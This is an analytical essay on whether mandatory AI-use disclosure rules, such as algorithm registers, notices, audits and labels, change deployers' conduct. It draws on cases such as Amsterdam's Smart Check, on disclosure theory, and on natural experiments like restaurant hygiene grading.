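# Does mandatory disclosure of AI use change how deployers behave?

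## What deployers are asked to disclose, and what counts as a change in behaviour

Mandatory disclosure rules require whoever uses an AI system to reveal that they use it, or to describe the system, to the public or to the people it affects. Governments have written such rules for their own departments, cities for employers, scientific journals for authors, and online platforms for the people who post on them. Many rule-makers hope the rules will do more than inform the public. An office that has to describe its fraud-scoring software on a public website might test the software more carefully first, stop using it, or fill in the form and carry on as before.

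A deployer is the organisation or person that uses an AI system, rather than the developer that built it. *Recital 13* of the European Union's AI Act similarly defines a deployer as any person or body, including a public authority, that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is therefore a deployer, and so is a designer who sells work made with an image generator, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not. The Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a body that has a system built for it and runs it under its own name, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. One body can be both a provider and a deployer, as Amsterdam was when its own staff built a risk score for welfare applications and then ran it on real applicants.

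A disclosure duty is a binding rule that requires deployers to reveal that they use AI or how they use it. The rule can be a law, a government policy or a platform's terms. Much of what governments publish about their AI is voluntary.

### The forms a duty takes

An algorithm register, also called an AI register or inventory, is a public list of the algorithmic or AI systems that a public body uses, with standard facts about each. The Netherlands has a national one, which includes Amsterdam's welfare risk score, Smart Check, under the machine-translated title *Researchworthiness* (Dutch Algorithm Register). The entry lists the tool's status as "Out of use" and describes its purpose, the data that went into it, the steps at which an employee reviewed its advice, and the impact assessments the city carried out.

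Unlike a register, which people have to look up, a notice goes to the people a system affects. The SVB, the Dutch agency that pays state pensions, tells its clients in *Prevention and Compliance algorithms* that it sorts people into risk profiles and that officers may pick anyone with such a profile for a check. It also names a second algorithm, which estimates how likely it is that a client who reports living alone in fact counts as living with another adult. Duties to give notice are older than recent AI laws. The EU's data protection regulation already requires organisations to tell people, when collecting their data, what the data are for.

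Published audits disclose an examiner's findings. *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") is a report by Rotterdam's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, on the municipality's use of algorithms. The court looked at one that picked welfare recipients for re-examination, among others, and warned that it could produce biased results. It carried out this audit on its own authority. When a disclosure rule requires an audit, the deployer has to obtain one and publish the result, as New York City requires of employers that use automated hiring tools.

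Labels appear either on the content itself or on the page that offers it. In August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter introduced a policy under which creators disclose their use of AI to potential backers, and *How to Disclose?* (2026) studies its effects. Some US states have passed similar disclosure rules for election material, while others prohibit AI-made election content, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026).

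The last form of disclosure, a safety or transparency report, is the responsibility of developers. After the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, some organisations, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face, published transparency reports in the EU's format. Meta announced that it would not sign the code. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, described both reactions in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?*. Such reports describe a model before or apart from any particular use of it, so they cover a deployer's conduct only indirectly.

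### From voluntary registers to compulsory ones

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city AI registers in September 2020. No law required the registers, and the two cities chose what to publish and how much. In the joint launch statement, the City of Helsinki's *Helsinki and Amsterdam first cities in the world*, Helsinki project manager Pasi Rautio said that AI in city services depends on residents' trust, which the city wanted to strengthen through openness.

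The UK government followed in November 2021 with a template for describing algorithmic tools, now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It planned to pilot the template with departments and other public bodies (*What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?*, 2021). The Dutch national register went online on 21 December 2022. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government said each public body was responsible for publishing its own algorithms, though it had asked several to publish, by the end of the year if possible, algorithms that had recently come under investigation.

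Governments then began to make disclosure compulsory. In the United States, an executive order and the Advancing American AI Act required federal agencies to inventory their uses of AI. The UK made its standard mandatory for government departments on 6 February 2024, and Australia required many of its agencies to publish AI transparency statements from February 2025. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, with a closed section for policing, migration, asylum and border control, as Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) note in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*. Compulsory registers are still rare. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) reports that of the 36 countries in an OECD survey, three said they had a mandatory repository of government AI uses and ten said they had one that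 agencies could contribute to voluntarily. The United States did not take part in the survey.

The UK shows the difference between mandatory and voluntary disclosure most clearly, because it uses one template for both. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), central departments must publish a record, from the pilot stage on, for any tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences a decision with public effect. The standard is only recommended for the rest of the public sector. The UK government's post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives an example of each: the energy department, which must publish a record, uses a tool to issue bill rebates automatically, and Camden Council in London, which can choose whether to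 publish one, uses a tool to spot tenants who are falling behind on rent.

A missing entry in a voluntary register gives no information about compliance, because no entry was required. Where registration is compulsory, a missing entry may be a breach, or it may result from a decision that the system falls outside the duty. In the UK, each organisation makes the first judgement about what the duty covers by mapping its own tools against the policy.

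### Four things a study can measure

Researchers who ask whether disclosure "works" often have different things in mind. There are four to keep apart.

| Measure | Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Did the deployer make the disclosure? | The register, website or label |
| Content | Is the disclosure accurate and informative? | The system's code, data or internal documents, set beside the disclosure |
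| Conduct | Did the deployer change what it does? | Records of tests, redesigns, purchases and withdrawals |
| Outcome | Are the people affected better off? | Error rates, payments or complaints, before and after |

Success on one of these does not ensure success on the next. In US food labelling, filing was much more common than accurate content. When the Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C levels. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rules that make developers describe their training data, cites this example. Its scheme is similar to the table and covers gaps between a rule's aim and the information it demands, between the duty on paper and its enforcement, and between published information and any change in practice.

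Smart Check can be followed through all four measures because reporters obtained the model and the city's data on it. Amsterdam began designing it in 2019. Until then, caseworkers had chosen which welfare applications to send to investigators, and the city found no wrongdoing in more than half of the investigations. The model was meant to choose better, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The full story is in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

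Amsterdam did everything one could ask on filing. It submitted Smart Check to the register in the spring of 2023, around the time it began a pilot on real applications.

The entry is detailed, and its account of the 15 inputs matches what the reporters found. But the city last edited it in September 2025, and it still contains the claim that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice "on almost all sensitive characteristics". That claim reflected tests done before the pilot. In the pilot, the model flagged more applications than intended, was no better than caseworkers at finding those that deserved a check, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The entry includes none of these results and still has the city's promise to judge the new method once the pilot is over.

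Few outsiders can check the content of a disclosure this way. Rotterdam ran a similar score from 2017. In its register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients* (Dutch Algorithm Register), the city stated that the algorithm processed no information that could directly lead to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the 2020 model and found 315 inputs, including age and gender. The city rebuilt the model every year, so a version without age may have existed, but the entry covers the whole period to 2022, including 2020. The reporters needed almost two years to get the material, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over so much.

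Amsterdam changed its behaviour. Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot.

Whether applicants are better off is much less clear. Ending the pilot may have spared some people an investigation, since the model flagged too many. But the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they, like the model in the pilot, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in the human process and has postponed it several times.

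Each section below identifies which of the four kinds of change its evidence supports, because a rise in register entries, for example, is evidence only of filing.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Smart Check's register entry appeared in 2023 and later changed to "Out of use", but other evidence points to causes besides the register. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard of the plan in the autumn of 2021, and its objections led the city to drop age and several other variables long before the entry existed. The pilot failed the city's own bias test. Groot Wassink later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify such a biased model, and that critics would rightly have attacked him for it. Fear of publicity evidently played a part, and the register may have added to that fear, but nobody can separate its effect from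 that of the other causes.

Self-selection makes this worse. Amsterdam had tested for bias, consulted its data protection officer and hired outside advisers before it filed anything. If cities with registers run their algorithms more carefully, the most likely reason is that careful cities set up registers. The best-known registers all began as the cities' own initiatives, so they provide little evidence of how compulsion would affect a body that would rather not publish. Such a body might have more to correct, but it might also put more effort into disclosing as little as possible.

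Showing that a rule changed a deployer's behaviour also requires knowing what the deployer did before the rule, and few deployers kept track. Rotterdam's auditors found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods. Only 10 of 36 countries report measuring any effect of their governments' AI, financial or otherwise, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). Amsterdam was a rare exception because it tested its own caseworkers, and without that test we could only guess at the outcome of the Smart Check affair.

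Disclosures are often the only data on deployers' AI use. The US federal inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, but agencies may have been using more AI, reporting more of what they already used, or both. The form changed every year and entries had no permanent identifiers, so Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, had to match entries by title, similarity score and eye. They declined to treat an unmatched entry as a new or abandoned system. Comparing disclosures with a second list does not resolve the uncertainty either. When Das and Guha compared the UK's 133 national records with 135 UK records in a European catalogue, they could confirm only six systems that appeared in both.

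Some real effects of disclosure rules don't show up in the public record. If an official drops a doubtful system while drafting its entry, the rule has had its best possible result, but the entry never appears and outsiders can't tell that the system existed.

A compulsory rule with a firm start date can avoid part of this problem. *How to Disclose?* uses a difference-in-differences design. It takes the change in results after Kickstarter's policy among the projects affected and subtracts the change among comparable projects over the same months, which removes trends common to both. But it measured how well projects raised money, which shows how backers reacted, not whether creators used AI differently. Even the start date can be hard to apply. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* could not determine exactly when candidates had posted the text on their websites, so it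 counted all text from a state with a law as subject to that law. Some of those laws apply only within a set number of days, so some of the unlabelled text may have broken no rule.

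## Theories of why disclosure should change conduct, and why it may not

A disclosure rule usually leaves the deployer free to carry on as before. For example, a city that has to describe its risk score in public does not have to make the score fairer or more accurate. Anyone who expects disclosure to improve the score has to explain how it would do so. The main explanations are older than the AI rules and come from research on food labels, loan terms, company accounts and similar subjects.

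### The action cycle

*Full Disclosure*, by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, compares eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen of them American, to examine whether such policies work. The book uses the term "targeted transparency" for policies in which a government forces organisations to publish specific facts in a standard form, so that readers' reactions push the organisations towards a policy goal. Freedom of information laws instead open government files in general.

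*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes the mechanism as an "action cycle". After a rule produces new information, readers have to use it in their usual decision-making and then act differently. The organisation must then notice and respond with a change that serves the policy. Under Los Angeles County's restaurant grading, for example, a diner sees a C in the window and goes elsewhere, and the owner sees takings fall and makes the kitchen cleaner.

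Many disclosures fail at the start because readers never take in the information. Fung and colleagues find that people use new facts when they seem valuable, fit their routines and make sense. Restaurants post their grades at the door, where people decide whether to eat there. US employers must post data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but one study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Few people would think to visit an online AI register before applying for welfare.

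Readers who understand a disclosure may still be unable to act on it. A worker who has read the chemical data sheet may have no other job to go to and no way to make managers switch chemicals. Similarly, welfare applicants cannot take their application to a city with a better algorithm. They can complain, vote or talk to a journalist, but each takes more effort than choosing another restaurant.

Readers also act in ways that don't serve the policy's aim. Congress wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight and cut calories rather than saturated fat. Fung and colleagues therefore say that a policy has "effects" when it changes behaviour, and is "effective" only when the change significantly advances the policy's aim.

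Organisations can miss or misread how people react to a disclosure. A cereal maker may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers want less sugar. A hospital will not learn that patients are worried about medical errors if it has no way to track those worries. Public bodies that run algorithms probably get weaker signals than either, because their clients can rarely go elsewhere.

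An organisation that notices the reaction to its disclosure will respond if that reaction affects something it cares about. A primary school with a poor report card might improve because enrolment drops, but not because its former pupils struggle to find jobs years later. Fung and colleagues list support, legitimacy and trust among the core goals of public agencies, which fits Groot Wassink's worry about having to defend a biased model in Amsterdam. Organisations can also respond by changing only what they report. Some American manufacturers lowered their reported toxic pollution by changing definitions or estimation methods.

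The more links the chain has, the less likely the whole chain is to hold. If each of the four links held 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

Organisations sometimes change their conduct before anyone reads what they disclose. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their figures were first published, and food companies brought out healthier products well before labels became compulsory. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, report similar early changes by water agencies that had to disclose contaminants. Fung and colleagues think managers were predicting how customers, employees or investors would react. Researchers who use a rule's start date as their baseline can miss changes that deployers have already made.

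### The argument that nobody needs a rule

The cycle begins with a government order. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that good performers would disclose without one.

A hypothetical example illustrates what economists call unravelling. Five recruitment agencies use AI to screen job applicants, and their systems deserve marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each agency knows its own mark and could prove it for free. Clients pay according to the mark they expect. If no agency discloses, clients assume the average, 3, so the agencies with 4 and 5 gain by revealing their marks. Clients then know that a silent agency has 1, 2 or 3 and assume 2, so the agency with 3 discloses too. That lowers the average of the silent agencies to 1.5, so the agency with 2 also discloses. Only the agency with 1 stays silent, and clients can infer its mark.

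This chain of disclosures stops early if disclosure costs something. Suppose five agencies have marks from 1 to 5, silent agencies are judged by their average, and disclosure costs the equivalent of 1.2 marks. The agency with 5 still gains by disclosing, since it moves from 3 to 5. That lowers the average of the silent agencies to 2.5, so the agency with 4 also discloses. The remaining three average 2, and the agency with 3 would gain only one mark by disclosing, which is less than the cost, so all three stay silent.

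Unravelling also fails if readers do not treat silence as a bad sign, cannot check claims, or disagree about what counts as good. Weil and colleagues add that buyers often weigh several things at once, such as a car's price, safety and fuel economy, and may lack the baseline knowledge to compare products.

Several of these conditions are missing for AI. Clients in the example know that every agency uses AI, but outsiders often don't know whether a given employer or city department does, so they can't infer anything from its silence. Where audiences dislike AI, the people with good news to disclose are those who work without it, but anyone can claim to do that because the claim is so hard to check. Public bodies have even less reason to disclose, since a welfare office gains nothing by showing that its algorithm is better than another city's.

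Weil and colleagues argue that a mandate is justified when such barriers deprive the public of critical information. They advise against a mandate when no agreed measure exists, when officials cannot explain the risk clearly, or when the agency in charge lacks the capacity to oversee the system. The first condition is a problem for AI, because people disagree about how to measure the fairness of a risk score.

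### Feeling watched and feeling licensed

The economic accounts assume that disclosers calculate how others will react. *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviewed research on how people actually behave when they give or receive disclosures. It found that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but a considerable effect on the people who provide it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

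Disclosure can improve conduct because disclosers tend to overestimate how much attention others pay to what they publish. Loewenstein and his co-authors call this the "telltale heart" effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who believes that everyone can hear his victim's heart. The effect could matter a great deal for AI registers, which probably have few readers. But it should wear off as offices publish entries, hear from nobody, and realize that few people are reading.

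Disclosure can instead feel like permission. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it, and some of the advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave higher figures than those who didn't have to. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

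The advisers may have expected listeners to discount their advice and inflated their figures to compensate, or they may have felt that a warned listener had no grounds for complaint. A deployer could similarly reason that whatever follows is fair because the notice told people about the algorithm. But the advisers were playing a short game with strangers, whereas a city or company has a reputation to protect over years. The experiment shows that the permission effect exists, but it does not establish that the effect is common among organisations.

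Organisations may also change their conduct because they have to prepare a disclosure, whether or not anyone reads it. This is a disciplining effect. For example, an official who has to fill in the field for "tests carried out" may find that nobody has tested the system. Fung and colleagues describe a related effect, in which environmental, safety or financial officers can use a disclosure duty to win support for improvements they had recommended without success. Both effects can occur without public attention, but they depend on the person who writes the disclosure having some influence over the system. That is doubtful when a communications team fills in the form after the purchase.

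### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think lawmakers should stop relying on disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, and surveyed studies of whether such rules work. They criticize required disclosures such as loan terms, medical consent forms and the warnings police read to suspects. They conclude that the rules regularly fail because the technique itself is flawed, not because they are poorly drafted.

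Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a process like the action cycle, but with more steps, and they are less hopeful that it will work. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts and define the duty clearly. Disclosers have to interpret the duty, collect the data and present them without burying them. Readers then have to find, understand and use the result, although most people dislike making the decisions it is meant to inform and try to avoid them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that better education does not solve these problems. Only about 15% of people who leave retirement seminars intending to change their investments do so. And a person who could master one notice still faces hundreds of others, which they call the accumulation problem.

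A common defence of mandatory disclosure is that a few expert readers are enough, because sellers who cannot tell experts from everyone else have to treat everyone well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt this because companies can often spot the careful readers and give them a better deal, and because watchdog groups can get information without a mandate, often by testing products themselves.

That last point is weaker for AI because outsiders cannot buy a welfare algorithm and test it at home, and even reporters had difficulty obtaining Rotterdam's. Outsiders can at least learn from a register that a system exists and whom to ask, even when the entry is misleading, as Rotterdam's was.

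Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure does harm. It takes up money and attention, and because much of the cost is fixed, it burdens small organisations more than large ones. It can also displace stronger protection. American courts can strike out an oppressive contract term if the seller hid it, but a seller who has handed over the required form can answer that nothing was hidden. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule may feel they have dealt with the problem. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) urges policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then look for a response that would help.

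Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with about 85% of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument but rejects their conclusion. He points out that they never define success, so any disclosure can be judged a success or a failure depending on the standard chosen. He adds that they leave out some successes, including rating systems, and that their cases are not a random sample. Craswell then distinguishes "static" disclosures, which help people choose among existing products, from "dynamic" ones, which give sellers a reason to improve their products.

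Most of the evidence about borrowers and patients concerns the static aim. It shows that readers did not understand the disclosures or did not choose better, but not whether the disclosers changed. AI registers are meant largely to serve the dynamic aim of changing deployers' conduct, so the critique applies to them only to the extent that this conduct depends on ordinary readers. If officials act because a journalist might look, or because filling in the form made them check, public indifference does not show that a register has failed.

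Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, defends disclosure along similar lines in *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review. He argues that a duty to report can lead a firm to assess itself, and cites fuel economy figures and audited company accounts as likely successes. He also objects that some of the critics' examples, such as Apple's long iTunes terms and conditions, are largely text that private lawyers wrote to protect the company, not disclosures that a government required. But Orts offers examples rather than measurements, and he concedes that disclosure may not lead to any improvement.

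### When hiding pays

Both sides of that debate mostly assume that those required to disclose AI use will do so. Whether they do depends on what they stand to lose by disclosing, and AI use is often easy to hide. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform such as YouTube that requires creators to label AI-made work, runs an imperfect detector, and punishes those it catches hiding AI use.

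| Creator's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Work without AI | (1 − r) − c |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc |
| Use AI and label it | (1 − r)fv − δc |

Work made without AI has a quality of 1 and costs *c* to produce. AI work has quality *v*, which can be above or below 1, and costs a fraction *δ* of *c*. The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue. Viewers credit labelled AI work with a fraction *f* of its real quality, and *f* varies by creator, from 0 if the audience rejects AI work entirely to 1 if the audience does not mind it. If the detector catches hidden AI, which happens with probability *β*, viewers apply a further discount, *k*, for the broken trust, and the platform imposes a penalty, *p*.

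Creators whose viewers strongly dislike AI do not use it, and those whose viewers hardly mind use it and label it. When all three choices occur, the creators in between use AI and hide it. With no penalty, creators do better by hiding AI use than by labelling it whenever *f*, the share of a labelled work's quality that viewers credit, is below (1 − β) / (1 − βk). In their charts, Wu and colleagues assume that the detector is right 60% of the time (β = 0.6) and that *k* is 0.8, which puts the threshold at about 0.77.

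When AI work is only moderately good, the platform's most profitable penalty for hiding AI use is high enough to deter it. As AI improves, the most profitable penalty is lower and allows some concealment, and when AI is very good it falls to zero, because punishment would reduce the value of popular content. The platform prefers to have a disclosure rule only when the quality of AI work and the savings it brings are both moderate.

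Compared with detection alone, the rule reduces the amount of unlabelled AI work that viewers see. It also lowers creators' total profit and, if AI work is better than human work, the average quality of content. Wu and colleagues derive these results from assumptions and do not test them on data. A government also need not set penalties to maximise advertising revenue. But online, the enforcer of a rule often profits from what it polices, and the model gives a reason to expect such rules to weaken as AI improves.

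A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what enforcement can and cannot achieve. A designer earns 100 from AI work without a label, 60 from AI work with a label, and 70 from work without AI. If the platform catches the designer hiding AI, the designer earns nothing and loses 50. (In the model of Wu and colleagues, a designer caught hiding AI still earns something.) If the chance of being caught is *q*, a designer who hides AI earns 100 × (1 − *q*) − 50 × *q* on average, or 100 − 150*q*.

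| Chance of detection | Hide AI | Label AI | Work without AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | 60 | 70 | Hide AI |
| 20% | 70 | 60 | 70 | Hiding and working without AI tie |
| 30% | 55 | 60 | 70 | Work without AI |

The designer hides the AI if the chance of detection is below 20% and stops using it if the chance is higher. Labelling is never the best choice, because labelled AI work earns 60 and work without AI earns 70. Doubling the loss from being caught to 100 lowers the threshold to 15%, but the designer still never labels. If the audience were friendlier and labelled AI work earned 80, then with the original loss of 50 the designer would label it once the chance of detection passed about 13%.

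A count of labels would be zero whether the rule had failed completely or had led designers to stop using AI. An observer would have to find out how designers work to tell which had happened. If the rule was meant to inform buyers, a designer who gives up AI to avoid the label is an unplanned effect, though buyers no longer face hidden AI use.

### Ritual disclosure

A deployer can comply with a disclosure rule without changing how it uses AI. The accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997), which examined the spread of audits through British companies, hospitals and universities in the 1980s and 1990s. Power observed that auditors often checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations learned to produce the kind of records auditors could check. The audits reassured outsiders but gave them little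 information about quality.

Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. In what he called decoupling, a few staff deal with the auditors while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, the audit's requirements change the work itself, and people start to favour whatever they can document. Both could happen with AI registers. A city's data office might write entries that the welfare department never sees, or a department might choose a system because it is easy to describe.

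Ritual disclosure meets the formal requirements of the duty but changes neither readers' choices nor the deployer's conduct. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's "empty but formally correct disclosure" is a similar idea, but a ritual disclosure can also be complete and accurate. An unread entry is not necessarily a ritual, because writing it may have led the department to fix a fault. Identifying a ritual disclosure therefore requires evidence of the deployer's conduct, not only the text of the entry.

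Disclosure that starts as a ritual can later affect conduct. Weil and colleagues found that some disclosure policies become costly and irrelevant, while others grow stronger once they have a constituency or companies benefit from them. A register that nobody uses in its first year may start to matter when a newspaper or a welfare rights group learns to search it.

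## Natural experiments with disclosure rules outside AI

American factories that use large amounts of certain toxic chemicals must report each year how much they release. *Eighteen Major Cases*, the appendix to *Full Disclosure*, reports that by the late 1990s the rule was credited with cutting releases by nearly half in little more than a decade. But that figure compares the factories only with their own past, so it cannot separate the rule's effect from any effects of new equipment, other pollution laws or falling production.

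A natural experiment occurs when a rule applies to some organisations but not to similar ones, for reasons that have little to do with how well they behave. Researchers can then use the exempt group to estimate what the others would have done without the rule. Several older disclosure rules created such exempt groups, and regulators had recorded the organisations' conduct for years before the rules began.

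### Comparing two changes

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, as the Kickstarter study did. For example, suppose 100 large water suppliers have to publish their violations of water standards and 100 small ones do not.

| Group | Violations in the year before | Violations in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large suppliers, which must publish | 50 | 35 | −15 |
| Small suppliers, which are exempt | 40 | 36 | −4 |

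Violations fell by 4 at the small suppliers, which were not subject to the rule, and by 15 at the large ones, which were. Assuming the large suppliers would also have improved by 4 without the rule, its estimated effect is −15 − (−4) = −11, or 11 fewer violations. Comparing the large suppliers only with their own past would give an estimate of 15 fewer, and comparing the two groups only in the second year would give 1 fewer.

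The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. They can also run a placebo test, which applies the same method as if the rule had begun earlier or in a place that never had it. If the method still finds an effect, something other than the rule must be producing it.

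### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known study of a disclosure rule concerns the restaurant grades discussed in the last section. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted for grade cards, which inspectors began to issue on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, one in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but the cards were designed to show the results in restaurant windows. Each city in the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, and until it did, restaurants there could choose whether to show their cards.

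Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined restaurant inspection results with confidential tax records. Hygiene scores rose by 5.3% where display of grade cards was compulsory and by 3.9% where it was voluntary, after allowing for two changes in how inspectors calculated scores. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Under compulsory display, diners evidently acted on the grades. Revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant, and by 0.7% at B-grade restaurants, but fell by 1% at C-grade restaurants.

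The higher scores are weaker evidence that kitchens became cleaner. After the cards arrived, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A. Some owners may have aimed for that score, but Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

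Jin and Leslie therefore turned to hospital admissions, which did not depend on inspectors' judgement. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a statistical model that also included other digestive disorders as a comparison, they attributed a 20% fall in food-related admissions to compulsory grades. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the hospital result in 61% of the adoption debates that later researchers identified.

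*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced Jin and Leslie's 20% result and then showed why it was unreliable. It extended the hospital records from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added data on illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the authorities. The longer record showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which peaked in the south of the state in 1994 and 1995. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Illness was therefore already falling quickly in Los Angeles when grading began. Northern California, which made up much of the comparison group, had escaped the outbreak.

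Neighbouring Orange County had the outbreak but no restaurant grades, which makes it a more informative comparison.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | 20.0 | 16.1 | −3.9 |
| Orange County | 20.3 | 12.0 | −8.3 |

Here the difference-in-differences is −3.9 − (−8.3) = +4.4 cases per 100,000 people. This is probably because both counties were recovering from the same outbreak at slightly different speeds, not because the grades caused extra cases. By 1999 their rates were 11.8 and 11.0.

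Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other southern counties, as if those had introduced grades in 1998, and found an apparent effect of about the same size.

A second flaw in the original model was that it forced food-related illness and other digestive disorders to follow the same trend in the comparison area, although food-related illness was falling and the other disorders were rising. With the rest of southern California as the comparison, the original model shows a reduction of about 24% in food-related admissions. Giving each type of illness its own trend changes the estimate to an increase of about 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. With all of California as the comparison, the corrected model still shows a reduction of roughly 18% under compulsory grading. That reduction shrinks to about 10%, again indistinguishable from zero,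 when the count includes campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study left out.

In their published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that food-related admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the fall is not statistically significant when compared with the rest of southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved restaurants there too. According to Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Jin and Leslie also concede that the model with separate trends is more trustworthy.

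Handan-Nader and Ho give several reasons to doubt the spillover. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and its decline began in 1994, well before anyone proposed the grades. Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, which inspectors visited once or twice a year, so any effect should have appeared first in Los Angeles and later elsewhere. Instead, the original model estimates drops of the same size across the region starting in the first quarter of 1998. Spillovers would also undermine the original study, which relied on differences between neighbouring areas.

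The critics have the stronger case, so the hospital data do not show that restaurant grading prevented illness, though they do not rule out a modest benefit. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year from 1995 to 1999. When Ho's team planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area, they found that even a 20% reduction would be hard to detect in hospital data.

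Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the revenue result is still evidence that diners responded. But Jin and Leslie had relied heavily on the hospital data to show that inspectors' leniency did not fully explain the higher scores, so the case that restaurants changed their conduct is also weaker.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study of hygiene scores in San Francisco, gives some evidence that restaurants respond to disclosure. When the review site Yelp began to show the city's scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. As in Los Angeles, the measure of conduct is still an inspector's report.

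### Drinking-water reports

Water suppliers are a closer parallel than restaurants to a public body that uses an algorithm, because their customers cannot switch to a competitor. In 1996, Congress required every community water supplier in the United States to compile an annual report for its customers, listing the contaminants it had found and any violations of water standards. The first reports, covering 1998, came out in 1999. Delivery rules depend on the supplier's size. Suppliers with up to 500 customers need only provide the report on request, and those with 501 to 9,999 must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Suppliers with 10,000 or more must mail it to customers, and those with at least 100,000 must also put it online.

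*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compares larger drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts, which had to mail water quality reports to customers, with smaller ones that did not. It covers 517 suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Before the rule, the larger suppliers broke a standard about once every two years on average. Mailing the reports reduced their total violations by 30–44% and their more serious health violations by 40–57%.

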